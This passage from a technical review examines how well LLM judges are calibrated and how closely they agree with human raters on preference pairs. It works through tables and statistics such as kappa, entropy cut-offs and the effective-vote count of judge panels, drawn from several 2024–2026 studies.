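| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The unweighted average error is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities fall in the top and bottom ranges, where the errors are 0.37 and 0.29, so their weighted average would probably be higher. The stated probabilities are informative at the extremes but not in between. A was better less often when its stated probability of being better was 69% than when it was 43%, though some of this may be noise, with 490 pairs spread over five ranges. It is also unclear which model supplied the token probabilities, since the study's main judge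 was GPT-5 and Hsiao lists GPT-5 as a model that does not return them.

Badshah and colleagues got a similar result for calibration and the opposite result for ranking. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, excluding pairs that people had judged to be ties. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 70B on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbot answers.

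| Source of confidence | Share of verdicts right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 80.2% | 0.073 | 0.472 |
| Token probability, one order | 80.2% | 0.138 | 0.735 |
| Same winner in both orders | 81.0% | 0.129 | 0.720 |
| Token probability, average of both orders | 81.0% | 0.112 | 0.736 |

The stated confidence has the lowest calibration error but is useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Across all four judges and three benchmarks, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than single-order token probabilities in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its AUROC was never above 0.502, while that of the token probabilities was between 0.66 and 0.80. A judge that is right about 80% of the time and nearly always reports a confidence of about 0.85 would produce this combination.

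Skywork-Critic, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned only to pick the better response, did even worse. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on all three benchmarks, with calibration errors of 0.271, 0.384 and 0.259. Assigning 0.5 to every verdict would produce the same errors, so the model apparently gave no usable confidence scores.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that a model can be well calibrated on one confidence signal and poorly calibrated on another.

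The 2026 paper therefore recommends that every evaluation state which signal it tests. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers, and the table above shows an example.

Whether token probabilities or stated confidence works better also depends on the model's generation. Hsiao tested 18 models on judging single responses, not pairs. When the models rated summaries, scores derived from token probabilities did better on subjective questions with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence did better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Better here means a higher rank correlation with expert ratings, not a lower calibration error.

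The prompt also affects calibration. Hsiao warned the judge in its prompt that it had been "consistently overconfident" in the past, and tested this on 2,700 judgments of whether a text was faithful to its source. The warning alone lowered the calibration error by 4.5 percentage points in older models and 3.6 points in newer ones. Having the judge argue both sides before deciding barely changed the calibration error. Together, the two additions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in the older models and raised it by 0.7 points in the newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they cut the calibration error from 9.1% to 3.3%.

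### Confident contradictions

A judge can assign high token probabilities to verdicts that contradict each other. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judge how relevant passages are to search queries. Human assessors had already graded the passages. When the models marked single passages as relevant or not, they overrated 19% to 45% of them and underrated 2% to 11%.

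Yu and colleagues also had the models choose between two passages with different human grades, showing each pair in both orders. In 24% to 45% of the pairs, the choice changed with the order. In about three quarters of these cases, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times. Where the choice was stable, the average confidence was 0.974 to 0.989 for right choices and 0.946 to 0.981 for wrong ones.

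Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability. Their averages don't quite establish this, because confidence values close to 1 can have nearly equal averages and still be in a useful order. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999 are close, but they imply odds of 19 to 1 and 999 to 1. The AUROC values in *SCOPE* suggest that token probabilities are in a somewhat useful order, at least for chat responses and mostly larger models.

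Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders turns these contradictions into uncertainty. If a judge gives 97% to whichever response comes first, each response averages 50% and the entropy is at its maximum. In *SCOPE*, averaging improved the AUROC in all 12 comparisons, though by as little as 0.001 in one. Averaging doesn't help when the judge prefers the worse response in both orders.

### An error limit for accepted verdicts

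Badshah and colleagues use the entropy to decide which verdicts to accept. The developer picks a maximum error rate, say 10%, and collects pairs with human labels. The method then finds the highest entropy cut-off at which the accepted verdicts satisfy:

number of errors ≤ 0.1 × number accepted − 1

A cut-off that accepts 100 verdicts on the labelled pairs may let through at most 9 errors, and one that accepts 500 may let through at most 49. Each limit is one error below 10% of the accepted verdicts, which leaves room for an error on the next, unseen pair. According to the paper's theorem, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts on new pairs is then at most 10%, however weak the judge, provided that the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

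The theorem is too strong as stated. If a judge guesses at random and there are ten labelled pairs, the rule accepts nothing unless all ten guesses are right, a 1 in 1,024 chance. But when that happens, the rule accepts every new verdict, and half of those are wrong. The proof treats the new pair as interchangeable with the labelled pairs, although the cut-off depends only on the labelled ones.

With 1,000 labelled pairs and competent judges, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% over 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with 12% to 27% when the judges had to decide every pair. The share of verdicts accepted ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. A cut-off set on one benchmark did not always keep errors this low on another. When Badshah and colleagues set it on RewardBench, where the judges do well, and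 applied it to Chatbot Arena, the error rate rose to between 15% and 20%.

A confidence cut-off is most useful if errors become steadily rarer as confidence rises. Jin and colleagues found that even with GPT-4, a strong judge, agreement with people did not always increase with confidence, whether the confidence came from token probabilities or simulated annotators. They propose training a small network to rank verdicts that people agree with above the others.

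### Probes on internal activations

Radharapu and colleagues, at Meta, fitted their probes to pairs in which one response is objectively correct and to pairs with human preferences. They tested the probes on held-out pairs of both kinds and on two benchmarks that were not used for fitting. The table gives the calibration error for two of their judges. "Votes" is the share of ten samples that gave the majority verdict.

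| Test data | Llama 70B: stated | Llama 70B: votes | Llama 70B: probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Qwen 32B: votes | Qwen 32B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (new) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

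The probes did best on correctness and on JudgeBench, with about a tenth of the computation needed for ten samples. Part of their advantage comes from being fitted to several thousand labeled outcomes, which calibrates them to how often the judge is right on that kind of data. The stated numbers and votes had no such correction.

The judges are right more often on RewardBench than on the data used to build the probes, so the probes' confidence is too low there. The judges' stated confidence is usually too high, but it happens to match their higher accuracy on RewardBench. A judge that always reports a confidence of 0.9 looks well calibrated on an easy benchmark and badly overconfident on a hard one. Differences in benchmark difficulty are therefore one reason studies of the same method disagree.

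### What counts as right when people disagree

In preference labeling, unlike in mathematics, whether a verdict is right depends on whose votes the researchers count. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response A and the judge picks A. The calibrated confidence is 0.6 if researchers compare the verdict with the vote of one randomly chosen rater, but close to 1 if they compare it with the majority vote of a very large panel. The same judge can therefore be calibrated on a dataset with one vote per pair and underconfident on one with majority labels.

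A soft label for a Bradley-Terry loss should be the first kind of number, because the loss treats the label as a preference probability. A developer who wants to find mislabelled pairs may prefer the second. For the opposing essays about cars, a judge would report 0.5 whether it correctly predicted an even split or had no idea what people think.

Disagreement among raters also limits what any method can achieve. If every pair in a dataset divides raters 60 to 40, no judge can match more than 60% of single votes, and a 10% error limit would rule out nearly all verdicts. To approximate such disagreement, Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of their calibration labels at random, and the share of verdicts accepted on Chatbot Arena fell from 43–58% to 1–9%. Many tests avoid the problem by leaving out close calls. *SCOPE* excluded ties, and Lee and colleagues excluded pairs with uncertain human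 labels. Judges would probably do worse than these tests suggest on a dataset like UltraFeedback, where small gaps are common.

### Confidence in the direction and the size of the gap

Calibration error depends only on the judge's confidence and whether it was right about which response is better, so it doesn't measure whether the judge's magnitudes are accurate. A judge could have zero calibration error and still assign a magnitude of 0.8 to every pair, or rate the typo as a larger defect than the overdose.

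In practice, a judge is more often right when the gap between two responses is larger. Landesberg had a judge directly compare 3,662 pairs that it had scored as ties when rating the responses separately. The judge was right 66% of the time when the gap between the reference scores was small and 94% of the time when it was large. If a judge's confidence matches its accuracy, that confidence therefore also gives some information about the size of the gap.

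A judge's confidence may not indicate how serious an error would be. Landesberg tested whether a judge's lead, meaning the difference between its two highest scores for a prompt, predicted where a better verdict would help most. A larger lead went with slightly fewer errors (a correlation of 0.06 with being right), but errors made with a large lead tended to be more serious. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the lead was almost uncorrelated with the benefit of consulting the reference scores.

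Asking for a range worked better. When the judge gave a 95% interval around each score, the interval's width had a correlation of 0.26 with that benefit. But only 74% of the intervals contained the true value, so the judge also underestimated its uncertainty about the scores.

Correcting the scale of a judge's scores doesn't help it identify the better response either. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to fit reference scores. Their correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the judges became no better at picking the best response, because the rescaling cannot move a lower score above a higher one.

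Magnitude needs its own test, in a unit that people can measure, such as points on a human rating scale. Pairs with a magnitude of 0.6 should then differ by twice as many points on average as pairs with a magnitude of 0.3. The confidence that SP2DPO multiplies by magnitude would have to be tested separately, by comparing it with the share of pairs whose direction is right.

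## Agreement between judges and human raters

A judge can agree with people about which response is better but disagree about how much better it is. Most studies of judges measure only the first kind of agreement, because most human preference data records only which response people preferred. When the data also records how strong the preference was, researchers usually combine both kinds of agreement into a single statistic, which depends mostly on whether the judge and the human raters preferred the same response.

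### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same response. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If a judge and a person each pick the longer response 90% of the time and otherwise have nothing in common, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

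Chance agreement is the rate expected if each rater kept the same overall proportion of each choice but assigned those choices to pairs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below it.

On a scale with several strengths, plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so "slightly better" against "better" costs as much as a disagreement about the winner. Weighted kappa penalizes larger differences more heavily, usually by the square of the distance between the two labels:

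weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

NVIDIA used a scale from −3 to 3 for HelpSteer3. On that scale, the penalty is 1 when the two labels are 2 and 3, 4 when they are −1 and 1, and 36 when they are −3 and 3.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it handles any number of raters and missing ratings. In its ordinal version, the distance between two grades depends on how many of the ratings fall between them, so replacing the codes 1, 2, 3 with 1, 3, 10 would leave alpha unchanged.

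Spearman's rank correlation does not use the size of the labels. It ranks the pairs by each rater's labels and correlates the two sets of ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both raters put the pairs in the same order.

A judge's scores can have a high correlation of any kind with human scores and still agree with them poorly. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge whose scores are always 0.3 points too low, which could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. In the study, 54 models graded answers against a reference answer. Of the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, only 27 also agreed with individual people about as closely as people agreed with one another, as measured by kappa.

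### Right on every direction, wrong on strength

Suppose a person and two judges label the same six pairs on the scale from −3 to 3. Both judges agree with the person about which response is better in every pair. However, one judge labels large differences as slight and slight ones as large, while the other labels every difference "better", the middle grade.

| Pair | Person | Reversing judge | Constant judge |
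|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

For the reversing judge, the squared differences are 4, 0, 4, 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. Comparing each of the person's labels with all six of the judge's gives the average expected by chance, 9.33. Weighted kappa is 1 − 2.67/9.33, or 0.71, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale. The "strength only" columns below show the results of the same calculations with the minus signs dropped from the labels.

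| Measure | Reversing judge, full labels | Reversing judge, strength only | Constant judge, full labels | Constant judge, strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on direction | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | −1.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.58 | −0.83 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation | 0.54 | −1.00 | 0.88 | Undefined |

The constant judge has a weighted kappa of 0.92, even though it supplies only the information in a binary label. Most of the variation in signed labels is between positive and negative labels, so a judge gets most of the possible score by picking the right winner. Over a long list of such pairs, a judge that always picked the right winner but chose the strength at random would score about 0.86. Claims about magnitude therefore need a statistic computed on the strengths alone.

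### How far people agree with one another

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports human agreement on labels that include strength. The data company Scale AI gave each pair of responses to three to five annotators, who either rated it on the same scale from −3 to 3 without a zero or marked both responses as too poor to compare. The researchers cleaned the votes in two steps and calculated weighted kappa at each stage.

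| Votes included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| The three closest votes on each pair, without pairs where these differ by more than 2 points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

The limit on the spread removed 10% of the pairs, and a further 22% had an average that rounded to 0. This left 7,118 pairs for training and validation. Keeping only the three closest votes also hides disagreement on pairs that remain. If four annotators vote −3, 1, 1 and 2, the −3 is dropped and the remaining votes all favor the same response.

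Filtering out disagreement is a reasonable way to clean training data, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues openly report the unfiltered agreement of 0.489. But because the filtering itself raised agreement to 0.878, a developer should expect a lower figure from two people who label the same pair independently. The 0.89 for HelpSteer3 comes from similarly filtered votes, whereas agreement on unfiltered votes was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

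The filtered figures are also poor evidence of agreement on strength, since annotators who agreed perfectly on direction but chose strengths at random would produce similar figures. The annotators surely did not choose strengths at random. The average preference on a pair correlated at 0.90 with the difference between its two responses' helpfulness scores, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of 3 or 4 points. However, the same annotators gave the scores and the preferences, one right after the other, so the correlation shows that people are consistent with themselves, and part of it again comes from direction.

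The comparison also shows that subtracting scores can miss preferences. Annotators had an overall preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores. A developer who computed gaps from the scores would have recorded these gaps as zero.

How closely people agree depends heavily on the task. In *Judge's Verdict*, experts scored answers against a reference using three grades, and the average kappa between two experts was 0.801. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study in which 288 people chose the better of two arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. Pairs of participants agreed only 56.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.118. A judge that agreed with individual raters 70% of the time would be disappointing on the first task and implausibly good on the second.

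### How often judges match human preferences

The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench reported that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. This is the most often quoted figure for judges, and many later papers cite it, including *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The figure measures only agreement on which response is better, not on how much better, and the judges and responses it is based on are long out of date.

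Newer studies cover harder or more varied material and generally find lower agreement. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, September 2026) tested 21 models as judges on 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. On average, a judge picked the response marked as preferred in 66.5% of cases, and the best judge, Kimi K3, did so in 72.7%. These figures don't cleanly measure agreement with people, because people marked the preferred responses in only some of the sources, while models marked them in others and benchmark designers in the rest.

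Cao and colleagues called a pair contested if at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict chose the minority response, which was true of 11,524 pairs. Two judges agreed on 49.8% of these and on 81.1% of the remaining pairs. The low figure is expected because the contested pairs were chosen for disagreement among the judges.

In a human study, seven people judged 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. On average, two raters agreed on 57.6% of their choices, while all seven agreed on two control pairs. Human votes played no part in the models' disagreement, so the low human agreement suggests that these pairs are hard or a matter of taste for people too. The study cannot show how common such pairs are because it used only 21 hand-picked ones.

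The judges also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated the first more insightful. They agreed on these attributes but weighted them differently. Across the whole collection, judges that chose opposite winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

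That last figure needs some caution because it includes only the comparisons on which both judges gave the same answer in both orders of presentation. When each judge answers once, agreement on attributes is 76.5%, no higher than agreement on the overall winner (76.7%). Across all 21 judges, when two judges picked opposite winners, they agreed much less about factual accuracy (64.2%) than about harmfulness (91.5%). So judges disagree partly about what the responses contain, not just about what matters in them.

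Judges disagree with the marked preferences partly because their priorities differ from those behind the labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights for them from each source's labels, which raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. Priorities also differ between sources. Choosing the more verbose response matches the label 79% of the time in one source and 27% in another, so a single agreement figure averages over different standards.

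### Where preferences diverge

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) examines why judges and human raters disagree. On its platform, users submit a dataset and a question, receive complete analyses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Three judges voted on 500 of these pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user on 66.2% of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2%.

| Choice | Users | Average of the three judges |
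|---|---|---|
| The report with more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| The report with more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| The analysis that finished sooner | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| The analysis with more tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| The analysis with more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Users tended to favour visual presentation, while the judges tended to favour signs of thorough work. In their explanations, the judges stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. On 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. They picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users picked it in 40.5%. In one survival analysis, the user chose the report with stronger charts, and the judges preferred the one that distinguished a non-significant result from evidence that two groups are equivalent.

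The judges themselves decided which responses were correct in this comparison, so unsurprisingly their labels favored those responses. If they were right about correctness, their disagreement with users is evidence against treating the users' votes as a standard of quality. Developers might prefer the judges' labels if they want a model to produce sound statistics, or the votes if they want satisfied users.

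The disagreements also changed the ranking of the 12 models on the platform. Sun and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the users' votes and to each judge's votes on the 500 pairs. The rank correlation with the users' ranking was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each pair has only one human vote, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed with the first. If two users would agree 70% of the time, the judges would agree with users about as often as users agree with each other.

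### Experts and judges on research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write research plans. For each of 100 goals from machine-learning papers, three experts compared a plan from the original model with one from a further-trained version, spending up to 45 minutes on each comparison. The table shows how well three judges matched the experts' majority verdict.

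| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini have nearly the same raw agreement with the experts but different kappas. The experts favoured the trained model's plan in 70% of their comparisons, so a judge that usually picks that plan will often agree with them even if it reads neither plan. On the full set of test goals, Gemini picked it 80% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 62%. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5-Thinking, so Gemini's 73.9% is a smaller improvement on chance. With about 100 goals, the margin of error on each kappa is roughly 0.2, so the difference between the two judges may be noise.

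The contrast between percent agreement and kappa is sharper on single criteria. Claude agreed with the experts on which plan better addressed the requirements 78.0% of the time, with a kappa of −0.09. Gemini agreed with them on which plan would lead to better outcomes 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.01. Neither result is evidence that the judge could tell for which goals the experts departed from their usual preference.

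It isn't clear that the experts could tell on which goals the trained model's plan was better. They were unanimous on 33 of the goals, 31 times for the trained model and twice for the original. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, regardless of the goal, about 37 of the verdicts would have been unanimous, 34 for the trained model and 3 for the original. Tied scores may have lowered the actual count. Still, the experts seem to have agreed that the trained model was better overall, but agreed much less about which goals it did better on. A majority of three such votes is a noisy target, so even an excellent judge would have a modest kappa against it.

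### Why a judge can seem to beat people

A judge's agreement with the majority or average of human raters is not comparable with the agreement between two individual raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by reanalysing three software benchmarks in which several people had scored the same items. The benchmarks covered code summaries, commit messages and code readability. As is usual in the field, the original studies combined the human scores for each item into one label, such as the median, and compared the judge with that label.

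The median cancels out some of the raters' individual errors. The judge therefore faces a smoother target than people do when researchers compare them with one another. He, Shan and colleagues propose two fairer comparisons, both based on ordinal alpha:

- The matched gap takes out one rater at a time and compares that person with the median of the others. The judge's agreement with the median of all the raters is then set against this human figure.
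- The pairwise gap uses no median. It compares the average agreement between the judge and one person with the average agreement between two people.

Six raters scored how well each commit message explained the reason for a change, and GPT-4 was the judge. The effect appears in the half of the messages on which the raters differed by 2 points or more.

| Comparison | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
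| Raw: people with each other, GPT-4 with the median | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Matched: one person with the median of the rest, GPT-4 with the median | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Pairwise: each with individual people | 0.39 | 0.46 |

GPT-4's large lead shrinks to 0.06 in the matched comparison, which is within the margin of error. In the pairwise comparison, it shrinks to 0.07, which is small but significant.

Choosing items because people disagreed on them favours the judge, as using a median does. Suppose a code summary deserves a 3, and two equally careful raters happen to give it a 2 and a 4. The summary counts as contested because of those two errors. A third rater of the same ability will probably give it something close to 3, midway between the other two scores. The third rater then appears to agree with the panel better than its members agree with each other, but only because the third rater's errors,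 like any judge's, did not affect which items were selected.

He, Shan and colleagues tested this by giving a person the judge's role. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had seemed to beat the matched human baseline by 0.43 for both Java and Python. When two raters determined which summaries were contested and a third person acted as the judge, that person also appeared to beat the raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Ordinary human raters therefore show the same apparent superiority. For the commit messages, the researchers used three raters to select the contested items and the other three as the human baseline, and GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03.

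Over all items, people did better than the judges in all nine matched comparisons (six criteria, three of them tested separately for Java and Python), by 0.03 to 0.30. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than the older judges, but they used the prompts that had worked best for the older models, which may have hurt their performance.

These benchmarks score single items, but the same corrections matter for preference pairs. In the study of arguments about plastics, GPT-5-mini matched the majority vote on 72.0% of the 50 pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. If every pair split the voters in the same proportion, 56% agreement would imply a split of about 67 to 33, because 0.67² + 0.33² is about 0.56. One person would then match the majority 67% of the time, so the judge's lead would be 5 points instead of 16. GPT-5-mini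 would agree with a randomly chosen person on about 57.5% of pairs (0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33), which is 1.5 points more than two people agree with each other. With 50 pairs, neither lead is strong evidence that the judge does better than a person.

### Model magnitudes against human strength ratings

None of these studies compares the magnitudes a judge assigned to a set of pairs with the strengths people assigned to the same pairs. Such direct tests seem to be rare at best. Cao and colleagues came close. They asked each judge for a magnitude and a confidence on every attribute, in more than 180 million calls, but did not analyse the answers. SP2DPO includes no comparison with people, Chittepu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts only with another model's scores, and Li and colleagues compared models with people only on single items.

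The research plans allow a rough comparison of the experts' average scores with the judges'. On a scale from 1 to 10, the experts gave the trained model's plans an average of 7.89 and the original model's 7.31, a gap of 0.58. In a separate comparison of the same two models with similar instructions, the three judges gave averages of 7.46 and 6.66, a gap of 0.80. The gaps are roughly similar in size, but the judges' averages would be the same even if they had assigned their large gaps to the wrong plans.

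Agreement on which response is better does not show whether a judge and people agree on the size of the gap. A judge that matches people on 67% of pairs might make most of its errors on pairs where people see little difference, which would do limited harm to a gap-weighted loss, or on pairs where they see a large one. The published percentage would be the same in both cases. A high weighted kappa does not show agreement on the size of the gap either, unless the researchers also report agreement on strength alone.

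NVIDIA has published individual votes for HelpSteer3, which provide much of the data for a proper test. A researcher could have a judge label the same pairs on the same scale and hold out one annotator at a time. The researcher would select the pairs on which the judge, the held-out annotator and another annotator all chose the same winner, then compare how well the judge's strengths and the held-out annotator's strengths each rank-correlate with the other annotator's. Agreement on direction would need a separate figure, because this selection excludes pairs on which they disagree. Ideally, the test would also include the votes that NVIDIA removed, because removing them increased agreement between the annotators.

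## Inconsistency and bias in gap labels

Averaging several labels reduces random errors, which vary between runs and between judges, but it doesn't remove a bias that shifts the labels the same way each time. If the judges on a panel share a bias, their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

Suppose response A is 1 point better than response B, and three judges estimate the gap with random errors of +1.2, −0.9 and −0.3. Positive numbers in the table favour A. In the last two rows, every judge also gives the longer response an undeserved 1.5 points.

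| Situation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Shared bias, B is longer | 0.7 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Shared bias, A is longer | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The random errors cancel exactly in this example, which would rarely happen in practice. If each judge's random error had a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the mean of three judges would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and in the mean of a hundred judges, 0.1 points. Adding judges would not remove the 1.5 points for length, whether their scores were combined by mean or median (SP2DPO uses both).

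If A is the better response, a bias towards longer responses inflates the gap when A is longer. When B is longer, the bias shrinks the gap, and reverses its direction only if the gap is smaller than the bias. For example, if A were 4 points better, a 1.5-point bias towards B would shrink the gap to 2.5 points, but A would still be labelled as better.

### Asking the same judge again

A judge can give nearly the same scores every time and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small local models score 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with three runs per model. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Averaging more runs would have helped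 little, since the runs were nearly identical.

The models also scored the answers too high, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by 10. A constant excess cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but the weak correlation means that many of the remaining differences are still wrong. Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model. The human scores agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two people, perhaps because many of the answers were obviously bad. Stronger judges may match human scores much better, but repeatable scores alone are not evidence that they do.

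### Adding other judges

Different judges would help more if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people decided the right answer to each item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

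effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Three such judges would be equivalent to 1.7, and the limit is 2.6 (1/0.391) however many are added. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates were predicted to reach about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

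The panel was also worth 2.0 votes on preference pairs from RewardBench. The formula also applies to averages of numerical gaps, but Kohli measured only errors in choices. An error that is the same on every item doesn't affect a correlation, so the formula wouldn't detect that a panel had overstated every gap by the same amount.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar overlap on a medical benchmark. When a specialised decision model gave a wrong answer, three language-model judges repeated it in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median of a panel rarely beat its most accurate member.

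*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges from different model families did not make independent errors when they shared a prompt. The prompt can also introduce bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with judge prompts that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with prompts that played those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions.

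### Where people and judges want an advertisement

The September 2026 benchmark *LLMAdBench* shows that language models share a preference that differs from people's. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement at the start of the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. People compared every pair of placements on six questions, including which version they preferred overall, and could call a tie. They made each comparison once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without the label, giving 18,576 judgments in total. Eight current models answered the same questions.

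Ai and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for ties and presentation order. Each rater's four placement scores below add up to one, and the ratio of two scores is the odds of choosing one placement over the other, ignoring ties and order effects.

| Advertisement | Rater | Start | Early | Late | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | People | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
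| Labelled | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.846 |
| Labelled | GPT-5.4 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.838 |
| Unlabelled | People | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Unlabelled | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.688 |
| Unlabelled | GPT-5.4 | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.549 |

With the label, people and all eight judges most often preferred placement at the end. People chose it over a late placement 59% of the time, while Claude did so 95% of the time. Claude preferred the same placement as people but overstated the gap, which was 2.85 in Bradley-Terry units, nearly eight times the 0.37 for people.

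Without the label, the direction of the preference is also wrong. People chose the late placement over the end 56% of the time, while Claude chose the end 80% of the time. All eight judges except Mistral Large 3 still ranked the end first.

The human scores combine the choices of about 30 people with different tastes, while each judge applies the same preferences to every pair. A single person might be as consistent as Claude. The scores therefore show that a judge's choices don't reproduce the group's preference probability. They don't show that the judge strongly favors placement at the end, and nobody in the study rated how much better one placement was.

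Pooling the judges did not help. The table gives the share of human answers that each method predicted. Guessing among the three options would score 33%.

| Method | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on human preferences | 50.5% | 55.8% |

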